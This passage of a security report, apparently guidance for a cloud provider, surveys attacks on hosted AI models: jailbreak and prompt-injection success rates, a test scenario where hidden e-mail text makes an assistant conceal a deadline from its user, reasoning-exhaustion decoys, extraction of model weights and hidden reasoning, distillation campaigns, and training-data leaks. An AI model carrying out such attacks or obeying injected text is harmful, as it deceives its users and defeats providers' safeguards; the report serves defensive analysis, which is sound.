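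Newer models aren't always harder to jailbreak. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares three Claude models under automated search and single persuasive messages. The attacks succeeded in 2.72% of attempts against Fable 5, 5.76% against Opus 4.8, and 8.19% against Fable 5.1, the newest of the three. A single persuasive message with no follow-up worked 7.63% of the time on Fable 5.1 and 0.42% on Fable 5. Anthropic (2026) similarly observes in its system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that Mythos 5.1 seemed to accept framings that made a harmful request look legitimate somewhat more readily than Mythos 5 did. Timm and colleagues found that a tester's biological jailbreaks, which were universal against Grok 4.3, were no longer universal against Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four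 fields.

An average success rate can also hide a few very effective attacks. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) applies 30 attacks to each of 10 models. Every attack on GPT-3.5-Turbo, a pre-2025 model, succeeded at least 50% of the time, with a mean of 78.8%. Some newer models had low averages, but a few attacks still worked very well on them. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks against agents, reports an average success rate of 34% against an undefended agent and 76% for the most successful attack. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the profile should record the worst result as well as the mean.

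The harm also depends on how useful the model remains after a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, while the much more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. A provider therefore can't assume that a jailbroken model will be too impaired to help with anything dangerous, especially if it is among the most capable available.

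The provider should also check the settings behind any test result it borrows, including the reasoning level and system prompt. Timm and colleagues say that more reasoning before the answer generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so a result at a high setting may overstate the resistance of a model that customers run at a low one. In Anthropic's child-safety tests with simulated users over several turns, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 84% of conversations through the plain API and in all of them on Anthropic's own chat site, which adds a system prompt. A cloud company whose customers write their own system prompts should plan for the lower figure. Hosting an open-weight model adds less risk than hosting a closed one, because attackers can run their own copy without the provider's safeguards.

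### Prompt injection

When an insurer's clerk pastes in a claim letter, the model receives the insurer's instructions, the clerk's request and the letter as one sequence of tokens. Special markers may show where each part begins, and developers train models to give some parts more authority than others. But this training only produces a tendency, and nothing in the software stops text in the letter from affecting the model as an instruction would. Programmers dealt with a similar problem in databases by sending commands and data separately, but a language model has no separate channel for commands.

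A simple rule against following instructions in documents wouldn't work, because users often want the model to do what a document asks, such as reply by Friday. The model has to judge which requests its user would endorse, and an attacker can write text that misleads it. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

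If a model has no tools, the worst result of an attack is usually a bad answer, which a careful reader might catch, but a model with tools can act before anyone reads its answer. In one test scenario, a user asks an assistant to look for urgent e-mails. Hidden text in a marketing message gets the assistant to mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks ordinary, so the user misses the deadline.

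That scenario comes from a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, they normally had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so even the stronger models kept failing occasionally as the attackers persisted.

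These conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger. The differences between models are more useful than the rates. General ability predicted these differences poorly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

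Dziemian and colleagues then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models to test how well they transferred. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on every other model. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, never worked on Opus 4.5 but worked 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models. Practising on a weak open-weight model therefore seems to help an attacker mostly against other weak models. A successful attack on a strong model is much more worrying for a provider with forty models, because it will probably work on many of the others.

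The success rate also depends on which attacks the testers choose. Opus 4.5 had a rate of 0.5% in the competition, but in a test with only "very strong" attacks, it failed 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

The competition has held rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), and has supplied a benchmark of 1,130 attacks that transfer well. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (2026) puts the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts at 2.0% for Opus 5, 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark. OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models ranged from 20.0% for Sol to 43.9% for Luna, so a shared name is little guide to a model's resistance. On a single attempt, the rates were 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol. Anthropic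 has an interest in these results, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public endpoints, which may have had some. Sol was more vulnerable than Opus 5 even though the FAR.AI study found no universal jailbreaks for it, so a provider shouldn't infer resistance to prompt injection from resistance to jailbreaks.

Results for one model can vary just as much with the task. Anthropic also tested four of its models with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the target. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded with reasoning on and no extra safeguards. The number in brackets is how many scenarios had at least one successful attempt. Attackers had 200 attempts per scenario for coding and computer use, and ten for browsing.

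| Model | Coding | Computer use | Web browsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 3.70% (11 of 129) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 31.5% (81 of 129) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 0.93% (9 of 129) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% (8 of 40) | 0.82% (4 of 14) | 29.7% (71 of 129) |

Mythos 5 was among the most robust models for coding, but it did almost as badly as Opus 4.8 for browsing. A provider that tested it only on coding would badly underestimate the risk to customers who use it for browsing. Reasoning didn't have a consistent effect. Turning it off raised the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 to 17.44% for coding but lowered it to 17.8% for browsing. VentureBeat wrote that other developers didn't break down their results by type of work the way the Opus 4.8 card did, so providers will have to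 run these tests themselves for most models.

With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 browsing scenarios. The Decoder's suggestion that the problem might be solved seems premature, because the attackers had only ten attempts per scenario and still succeeded in 4 of 40 coding scenarios with Anthropic's injection detectors on. The safeguards are also part of Anthropic's own products, so a cloud company that hosts only the model should assume that the figures in the table apply unless it has added comparable safeguards.

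An injection can do damage without achieving the attacker's aim. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that covers several families of models, reports an average success rate of 19.6% for injections, and also finds that they reduce the completion of ordinary tasks. GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks without an injection and 62.6% when the material contained one.

The most important facts for the profile are who can write the text the model reads and what the model can do after reading it. Removing the e-mail assistant's reply tool, or having a person approve each message, would reduce the harm even if the model were as easy to fool as before. A model that only summarises its own user's notes is at much lower risk, but that risk rises if a customer connects it to a mailbox.

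### Resource exhaustion

An attacker can exhaust a model's computing resources without sending many requests, because some inputs make the model compute for far longer than usual. In 2020, researchers described "sponge examples", inputs designed to make a neural network use as much energy and time as possible. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) point out in *OverThink* that early attacks of this kind were not designed to keep the model's answers correct, so a user could see that something was wrong.

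Attackers can also waste computing time by making a reasoning model reason for longer than a task requires. This is harder to notice because the length of the reasoning normally varies with the task, and users often can't see the reasoning. Kumar and colleagues hid decoy puzzles in documents that a model would read while answering a user's question. The model worked through the puzzle before answering the question. A question about landing on Mars normally took 384 reasoning tokens, but it took 10,624 with a decoy in the source text.

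The hardest puzzles didn't prolong reasoning the most. Three reasoning models spent an average of 21,080 tokens on a sudoku but only 8,923 on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the sudoku took more tokens because it has many small steps that a model can check, so the model keeps finding mistakes and going back. Another way to prolong reasoning, discussed in *Inducing Overthink* (2026), is to leave out a fact that the question depends on. Models often repeat the same reasoning instead of saying that they can't answer.

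On three sets of test questions, the decoys increased the number of reasoning tokens by factors of 13, 46 and 12. Decoys in the files that coding agents read increased it by a factor of up to 17, while altered images increased it by a factor of only 2.7. Longer outputs take longer to produce and can delay other customers' requests. Filters may miss the decoys because a sudoku is not harmful content.

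Who loses money depends on the contract. If the provider charges by the token, the company that built the application pays, and the provider may earn more from the attack until that company complains. Kumar and colleagues quote a price of $270 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5 Pro, so 10,000 unnecessary tokens would cost $2.70. If the provider sells access at a flat rate, the provider bears the cost.

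A reasoning model that reads web pages and has no limit on its reasoning is the most exposed to decoys. A limit caps the loss, but the customer may then pay for an incomplete or empty answer. If the model reads only what its paying customer writes, only someone with a flat-rate account or a stolen key has much reason to plant a decoy. The invoice classifier does about the same amount of calculation for every scan of a given size, so decoys don't work on it. Its provider mainly has to limit the size and number of files.

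## Copying a model through its API

A customer who sends enough questions to a hosted model may be able to copy it without access to the files that hold its weights. Stealing those files requires breaking into the provider's machines or finding an insider, while copying through the API requires only an account. Some attackers try to work out the weights themselves, which can recover all of a simple model but only a small part of a large one. Others train their own model to imitate the original. Almost all the copying that companies and governments complained about in 2026 was imitation.

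### Recovering the numbers

Exact recovery is easiest to follow with a model that does little more than add. Suppose an insurer hosts a fraud model that multiplies each of d facts about a claim by a weight, adds up the results and then adds a constant, b, called the bias. A standard formula converts the total into p, the probability of fraud, and the API returns p. Running the formula backwards gives:

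ln(p / (1 − p)) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd + b

The attacker chose the facts, x1 to xd, and can calculate the left side from the model's answer, so only the d weights and the bias are unknown. Each query gives one linear equation, so solving for them takes d + 1 queries, as long as no equation follows from the others. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) describes this attack.

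Suppose a logistic regression model estimates the chance that a claim is fraudulent from its size in thousands of pounds and the number of earlier claims. The attacker first submits a claim with zero for both, and the API returns 4.743%, which is a log-odds of −3. Because both inputs are zero, −3 must be the bias. A claim of £1,000 with no earlier claims returns 5.732%, or −2.8, so the first weight is 0.2. A claim of zero with one earlier claim returns 9.112%, or −2.3, so the second weight is 0.7. After these three queries, the attacker can calculate without using the API that the model would give a £10,000 claim with two earlier claims a 60% chance of fraud.

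Rounding makes the copy less accurate. If the API returned whole percentages, a copy built from the same three queries would score that last claim at 56%, though the attacker could reduce the error by sending more queries. If the API returned only "fraud" or "not fraud", the attacker would have to search for the points where the answer changes, as in black-box evasion. That search reveals the weights only up to a common factor, which is enough to copy every decision.

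The machine learning services of 2016 are gone, but companies still host small models of this kind. An attacker could copy one with 1,000 inputs in 1,001 queries, and many legitimate customers send more than that in a day.

A large language model doesn't yield to the same method, because it has many layers and the steps between them aren't linear. Its last step is linear, however. Carlini and colleagues (2024) used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Before it chooses a token, the model has summarised everything it has read in a list of k numbers, the hidden vector h. It multiplies h by a matrix W to get s, a list with one score for each token in its vocabulary:

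s = W·h

The vocabulary might have 100,000 tokens, while k, the width of the hidden layer, is only a few thousand. For every prompt, the list of scores s is a weighted sum of the same k columns of W. In a toy model with three tokens and a width of two, each list of scores would be a point in three-dimensional space, but all the points would lie on a flat plane. Plotting a few of them would show that the width was two. For a real model, the attacker collects more than k lists of scores and uses a standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, to count the independent directions they span. The count stops rising at k, so the attacker learns the width of the hidden layer.

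The same calculation recovers W up to multiplication by an unknown invertible k-by-k matrix A. For any such A, a model with W·A in place of W and A⁻¹·h in place of h would produce the same scores, so no number of queries can distinguish the two models.

The APIs of the time returned probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, but they let customers raise the score of any token. An attacker could reconstruct the full list of scores by raising each token's score until it appeared among those few, then subtracting the added amount. Carlini and colleagues used this method to recover the last layers of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They estimated that recovering the last layer of GPT-3.5-Turbo would cost less than $2,000.

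OpenAI and Google responded by changing their APIs to make the attack harder. Among other defences, Carlini and colleagues suggested preventing customers from combining score adjustments with returned probabilities in a single request, though they also had a slower attack that needed no probabilities. The models they attacked are long out of date, but the algebra still holds for any private model whose provider offers both options.

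Even an attacker who recovers all of W has only a small part of the model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,000, W has 400 million numbers, which is 0.4% of a model with 100 billion weights. If the developer keeps the model's size secret, the width is a useful clue to it, but a rival who wants the model's abilities has to get them another way.

### Training an imitation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The developer writes prompts that cover the skills it wants, sends them to the teacher, discards the bad answers and trains the student to produce the rest. For an answer with n tokens, the training adjusts the student's weights to make this sum small:

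−[ln q(t1) + ln q(t2) + … + ln q(tn)]

Here q(t1) is the probability that the student gave to the teacher's first token, q(t2) is the probability it gave to the second token given the first, and so on. The student trains on every token the teacher wrote. Its internal design can be quite different from the teacher's, since it uses only the teacher's text.

Developers routinely copy their own models this way to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when someone does it to another company's model without permission. Collecting 16 million answers would cost $800,000 if they averaged 2,000 tokens each and the API charged $25 per million output tokens. That is within the budget of OC3 attackers on RAND's scale, a category that includes cybercrime syndicates, and far below the cost of developing a leading model.

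A distiller can also use the teacher to grade answers or write training tasks. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts that had Claude models grade other answers against a set of criteria. The distiller can use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training favours those that score well. Other distillers sought tens of thousands of new tasks for the same kind of training. A provider that looks only for customers who collect long answers could miss both uses.

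Copying can also spread dangerous abilities, because a student model doesn't necessarily learn to refuse. Someone collecting skills has little use for refusals, and so has good reason to remove them before training. Anthropic argues that models built this way are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Its main example is GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai). According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic accuses Zhipu of drawing GLM-5.3's cyber skills partly from American models, and a US government centre has assessed the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date.

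Smaller companies can be victims too. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* quotes Google's John Hultquist, who warned that firms running their own models face the same risk, particularly if they trained those models on sensitive business data. A competitor could send its own invoices to the invoice classifier and train a copy on the labels that come back. It could then also use the copy to prepare evasion attacks.

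### Why attackers want the hidden reasoning

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it gives a one-line answer. A student model that sees this reasoning, and not just the answer, gets an example of how to break up the problem, check a step and go back after a mistake. The Tribune quotes Anthropic as calling these transcripts the most valuable kind of data for a distiller. Many APIs therefore return only the answer and perhaps a short summary of the reasoning.

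Distillers have several ways to work around a model's hidden reasoning. One is to ask the model to look at a finished answer and write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to it. The result is a reconstruction rather than the model's original reasoning, but a student model can still learn from it. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek sent Claude prompts of this kind.

*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) describes how to make such reconstructions without the target's help. It introduces "trace inversion" models, which generate a detailed chain of reasoning from a question, the target's answer and, if there is one, its summary. The generated chains overlapped heavily with the real reasoning where it was available for comparison. Student models trained on these chains did better in mathematics, science and coding than those trained on other models'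 answers and summaries.

Other attackers try to obtain the model's actual reasoning text. A reasoning model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task over several requests. To avoid storing that reasoning, the provider encrypts it and sends the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request. The customer can't read the block, but the provider's systems decrypt it for the model. An attacker can therefore try to extract the text without breaking the encryption, by sending a block from one conversation into another and getting the model there to write out its contents.

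*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that this attack worked on the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, using a jailbroken model from the same provider as the decoder. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* explains that the decoder was a weaker model than the one that produced the reasoning. A strong model's hidden reasoning was therefore only as secure as the most easily jailbroken model that could read its blocks. The recovered text had roughly as many tokens as the API had reported for the hidden reasoning, which suggests that little was missing but doesn't prove that the words were right. The same attacks no longer worked when the researchers tried them again after the three companies had acknowledged their report.

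### The campaigns reported in 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and its ban on commercial use from China. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The main targets were coding, reasoning and tool use.

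Anthropic based the accusations on matching network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched metadata from the Moonshot requests to senior employees' public profiles. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

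The laboratories reached Claude through companies that resell access in bulk. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. It spread the accounts across Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms, so banning one account or closing one route had little effect.

Other developers made similar complaints that month. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes a Google report on a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to reproduce the reasoning of Google's Gemini models in languages other than English. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese companies were using networks of unauthorised resellers to get round its controls.

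In September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the accusation official. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three laboratories in Anthropic's account. The agencies accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, and think the Chinese government probably knew.

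Any company that hosts other developers' models should worry about the routes the agencies describe. Distillers send requests through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers, and aggregators, which offer many models behind one API and automatically obscure who is sending the requests. Distillers get around geographical limits by using a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If one route closes, their software switches to another. They also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

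OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* disclosed a more specialised attack on 30 September. From the beginning of July, somebody tried to extract the protected reasoning of OpenAI's models, partly by moving encrypted blocks between conversations. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 requests that followed an extraction pattern, from more than 4,000 users. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* adds that OpenAI traced related prompts to a cluster of over 15,000 users and had stopped the campaign by 28 July. OpenAI attributes a core part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, but isn't sure one group was behind all of it. It hasn't disclosed how many requests succeeded.

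### Why a limit on each account fails

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 of the 16 million exchanges each. Anthropic doesn't give the length of the campaigns, but over a month this would be 22 exchanges a day, which a clerk at an insurance company could easily send in a morning. To cut the total to a tenth, Anthropic would have had to stop every account after 67 exchanges, and it would have lost most of its honest customers long before it stopped the distillers.

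The number of exchanges per account varied. According to Anthropic, Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, or at least 3,400 per account. A limit per account might have slowed Moonshot down, but the other 13 million exchanges came from over 23,000 accounts, an average of less than 600 each. Later cases had even lower averages. One is in Anthropic's September report on misuse, where, according to Tom's Hardware, the company accuses Moonshot of relaying its own customers' requests to Claude through fraudulent accounts.

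| Activity | Requests | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories' exchanges with Claude (February account) | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | About 670 |
| Requests that Moonshot relayed to Claude in ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 56 |
| Extraction requests to OpenAI's models in two days | 16,000 | Over 4,000 | Fewer than 4 |

The cases differ in period and purpose, so the table doesn't prove that distillers are sending fewer requests per account. But in the two later cases an account sent only two to six of these requests a day, and paying customers wouldn't tolerate a limit low enough to catch that.

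The provider has to look at accounts together. Anthropic found groups of accounts that shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests on the same timetable. It also found that hundreds of accounts had sent variations of one harmless-looking prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The agencies suggest watching for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce.

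These signs don't prove that someone is copying a model. A company testing a new application may also send thousands of nearly identical prompts, and a university may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card. Copying is even harder to distinguish from legitimate use when a reseller mixes in real customers' requests.

### The replies, and the doubts

Moonshot denied in July creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it "too early" at that point to judge whether Moonshot had copied his company's models in this way. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for naming Moonshot in its September disclosure. Z.ai didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claims. The Chinese embassy dismissed an earlier White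 House memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" as "pure slander", according to PC Gamer.

The agencies' advisory lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek supposedly used to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the agencies themselves date R1 to early 2025. Perhaps they meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model that nobody needs to extract from an API. Providers therefore shouldn't treat the lists as a precise record of which models the distillers wanted, though these discrepancies don't show that the main accusation is false.

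It is harder to say how much the copying helped. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* treats this as the core question raised by Anthropic's February account. The agencies consider distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. Anthropic makes the milder claim that the laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer and also a political one, because it uses this claim to defend export controls on chips, which it has long supported.

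The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the collected answers improved a model. At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 300 million tokens and MiniMax's 13 million would total 26 billion, while a large model's training data contains trillions. But a small set of good examples can make a large difference late in training, when a developer is teaching a model to reason or use tools. The clearest test would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers, which only the accused companies could do.

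Some critics also question the accusers' right to complain. Computer Weekly points out that Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its use of pirated books, and that OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases over its training data. This is a fair point about consistency, but it makes little difference to a cloud company's analysis, because a provider that has promised to protect a developer's model has to consider distillation regardless of how the developer obtained its training data.

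### Defences and what they cost

Anthropic reports the largest measured effect. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026), it estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. The estimate is based on the number of reasoning tokens they extract, which The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes as "10 to 100 times lower" than before.

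Anthropic restricted how reasoning data can move between accounts, which helps counter replayed reasoning blocks. It also added a two-stage classifier to detect and block attempts to extract reasoning. Persistent offenders face bans, usage caps and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

The figure is encouraging but has clear limits. Anthropic measured its own defences, and it can count only the extraction it detects. The measure also leaves out final answers, grades and new tasks, all of which a distiller can use. A laboratory that switched from extracting the real reasoning to trace inversion would count as a success for Anthropic, even though it was still copying Claude. Nobody has yet shown that the student models got worse.

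Measures against distillation also burden honest users. Anthropic gives the classifier's false-positive rate as below 0.1%, but a busy API handles so many honest requests that even a low rate can produce many false alarms. If one request in a thousand came from a distiller and the classifier caught every one, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would mean 1,000 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones per million requests. The real rate may be well below 0.1%, and most wrongly blocked customers can try again. An innocent customer whom Anthropic mistakes for a persistent offender would be worse off, since it might lose its account or pay for refused queries. Anthropic has also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, because fraudsters often used those programmes.

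The defences also cost the company money. The Tribune reports that Anthropic turned away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A cloud company that earns a fee on every token has the same reason to hesitate to adopt such defences, and a smaller one might find it harder to give up the income.

NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a subtler defence, which is to slightly alter the answers sent to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful as training data. This avoids alerting the attackers that the provider has found them. But the agencies also describe distillers who run sophisticated quality checks to detect such countermeasures. An honest customer under suspicion probably has no such checks and might unknowingly rely on a worse answer. For the insurer's assistant, a slightly wrong summary of a claim could do more harm than a refusal, so a provider should be much surer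 of its suspicion before altering an answer than before blocking one.

Most of these measures work best when companies share what they observe, because distillers spread their requests across several companies. A cloud company that hosts another developer's closed model may not recognise a prompt that the developer has seen thousands of times elsewhere. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories and with cloud providers. Indicators such as payment details and network addresses can link accounts without exposing what customers wrote. They are still personal or commercial data, so the contract should specify who may receive them.

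The protections may also differ between a developer's own service and a partner's. After the July campaign, OpenAI added checks that hold back streamed output if it might expose reasoning, and strengthened the separation of hidden reasoning between users, organisations and model families. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI's next step is to make sure partner-hosted deployments have the same protections as its own tools. Until a developer confirms this for a model, the cloud company hosting it should test whether an encrypted block from one account still works in another, and whether an older or weaker model on the same platform can read it.

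## Leaks of training data and of other customers' prompts

A hosted model can also leak information about people who never agreed to that risk. Its weights retain traces of the training data, so an attacker may be able to find out whether a record was in that data, or get the model to output parts of it. Customers' prompts can leak too, even if the model never repeats them. An attacker may be able to infer what another customer has been asking about from the speed of a reply or the size of encrypted packets alone.

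### Was this record in the training data?

A model usually has a lower loss on its training examples than on similar ones it has never seen. The simplest membership inference test relies on this difference. The attacker takes a record x with n tokens, obtains the probability p that the model gives to each token in turn, and calculates the average loss:

L(x) = −[ln p(t1) + ln p(t2) + … + ln p(tn)] / n

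If the loss L(x) is below a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses that the record was in the training data. For the invoice classifier, the loss is −ln p, where p is the API's score for the right label. An invoice with a score of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one with a score of 0.70 has a loss of 0.36, so with a threshold of 0.1 the attacker would guess that only the first was in the training data.

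This test often fails because some records, such as standard form letters, have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) describes a dataset in which about 3,500 records from outside the training set had a loss of zero, so no threshold could bring the false-positive rate (the share of outside records wrongly flagged) below about 33%. At best, about 58% of the flagged records were in the training set, compared with 50% for guessing.

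An attacker can test whether a person's data was used to train a model, but the test's average score doesn't show how much harm it can do. Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, 100 of whom are in the training data. A test that catches half of the 100, with a false-positive rate of 10%, flags 50 of the right people and 9,990 of the wrong ones. Another test catches only five of the 100, but its false-positive rate is 0.001%, so it flags only about one wrong person. The first test has a better average score, but the second does much more harm because the attacker can act on its results.

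*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) argues for reporting the true-positive rate (the share of training records that the test identifies) at a fixed, very low false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the plain loss test identified none of the training records. Earlier research had often reported results at false-positive rates between 3% and 40%. *LeakBoost* (2026) still reports results at a low false-positive rate, and a provider offered a reassuring average should ask for the same figure.

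Stronger tests account for how easy each record is to predict. The attacker trains some models with the record and some without it, then checks which group's loss on the record is closer to the target model's. With either kind of test, the attacker needs a copy of the record, or a good guess at it, and a way to estimate the loss. The provider can check whether the API returns confidence scores or token probabilities, and whether knowing that a record was in the training set would reveal anything about a person.

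### Reciting the training data

Extraction can do more damage because the attacker doesn't need to have the whole record already. In the best-known case, in 2023, Nasr and colleagues extracted training data from ChatGPT 3.5 by prompting it to repeat a single word forever. They counted only passages of at least 50 tokens that exactly matched text the developer had probably used, since a match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. The longest was just over 4,000 characters.

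In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extracted much more text from newer models. They gave each model a sentence or two from the start of a book and told it to continue word for word. If it did, they kept asking for more until it refused or reached the end, or until they hit their query limit. If it refused at the start, they tried a simple automated jailbreak that sends many garbled versions of the same instruction. They counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly. The table shows their results for the first Harry Potter book.

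| Model | Share of the book recovered | Jailbreak attempts | Cost of the continuation queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 | $1.37 |

The settings differed between models, so the table isn't a ranking. The choice of books also favoured extraction, because an open-weight model was known to have memorised most of them. Even so, most of the experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tried a novel published after the developers had finished collecting training data, and all four models failed to continue it.

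Ahmed and colleagues ran these experiments in August and September 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four. But the results show that a single refusal is little evidence that a text isn't in the weights. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter, but it sometimes complied with a request that it had earlier refused. By restarting it at later chapters, Ahmed and colleagues could look for text that the first refusal had hidden. A provider that tests for extraction should therefore repeat its requests.

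### Models fine-tuned on private records

A private letter that appears once among trillions of tokens is much harder to extract from a model than a famous book, which appears on the web many times and so gives the model many chances to memorise it. A text that appears only once is easier to extract if it is in the fine-tuning data, because that dataset is small and the model often goes through it several times.

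Suppose the insurer fine-tunes an open-weight model on 20,000 claim letters. An attacker who suspects that a particular letter was among them can download the original model and compare the two losses:

L_original(x) − L_fine-tuned(x)

A form letter's loss might be 0.4 on the original model and 0.3 on the fine-tuned version, a difference of only 0.1. The loss on an unusual letter about a burst pipe might fall from 2.9 to 1.1. Comparing against the original model corrects for how easy each text is, so the attacker doesn't have to train any models. The comparison requires the fine-tuned model's API to reveal probabilities for text that the attacker supplies.

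The consequences also differ. The original model's developer may have a copyright problem if the model reproduces a novel, but if the fine-tuned model reproduces a claim letter, the insurer has disclosed somebody's medical history. The severity depends on who can query the model. Claims staff may already have access to every letter, but if the insurer puts the same model behind a chatbot for policyholders, one of them might obtain another's letter. The fine-tuned model should therefore have its own threat profile that records what the letters contain, how often any of them repeat, who can send queries and what the API returns.

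Fine-tuning may also cause a model to reproduce text from its original training. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books, then prompting them with plot summaries of other books by the same author. The fine-tuning caused the models to reproduce text verbatim from books that were not in the fine-tuning set. This suggests that the developers' safeguards had suppressed the text without removing it. If a provider lets customers fine-tune a model, testing whether the original refuses to recite books doesn't show whether the fine-tuned version will also refuse.

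### What differential privacy guarantees

Marshall and colleagues named differential privacy as the likely remedy for membership inference in 2019, when they still called it a nascent field at Microsoft. It limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let M be the training procedure, which includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if this holds for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models:

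P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

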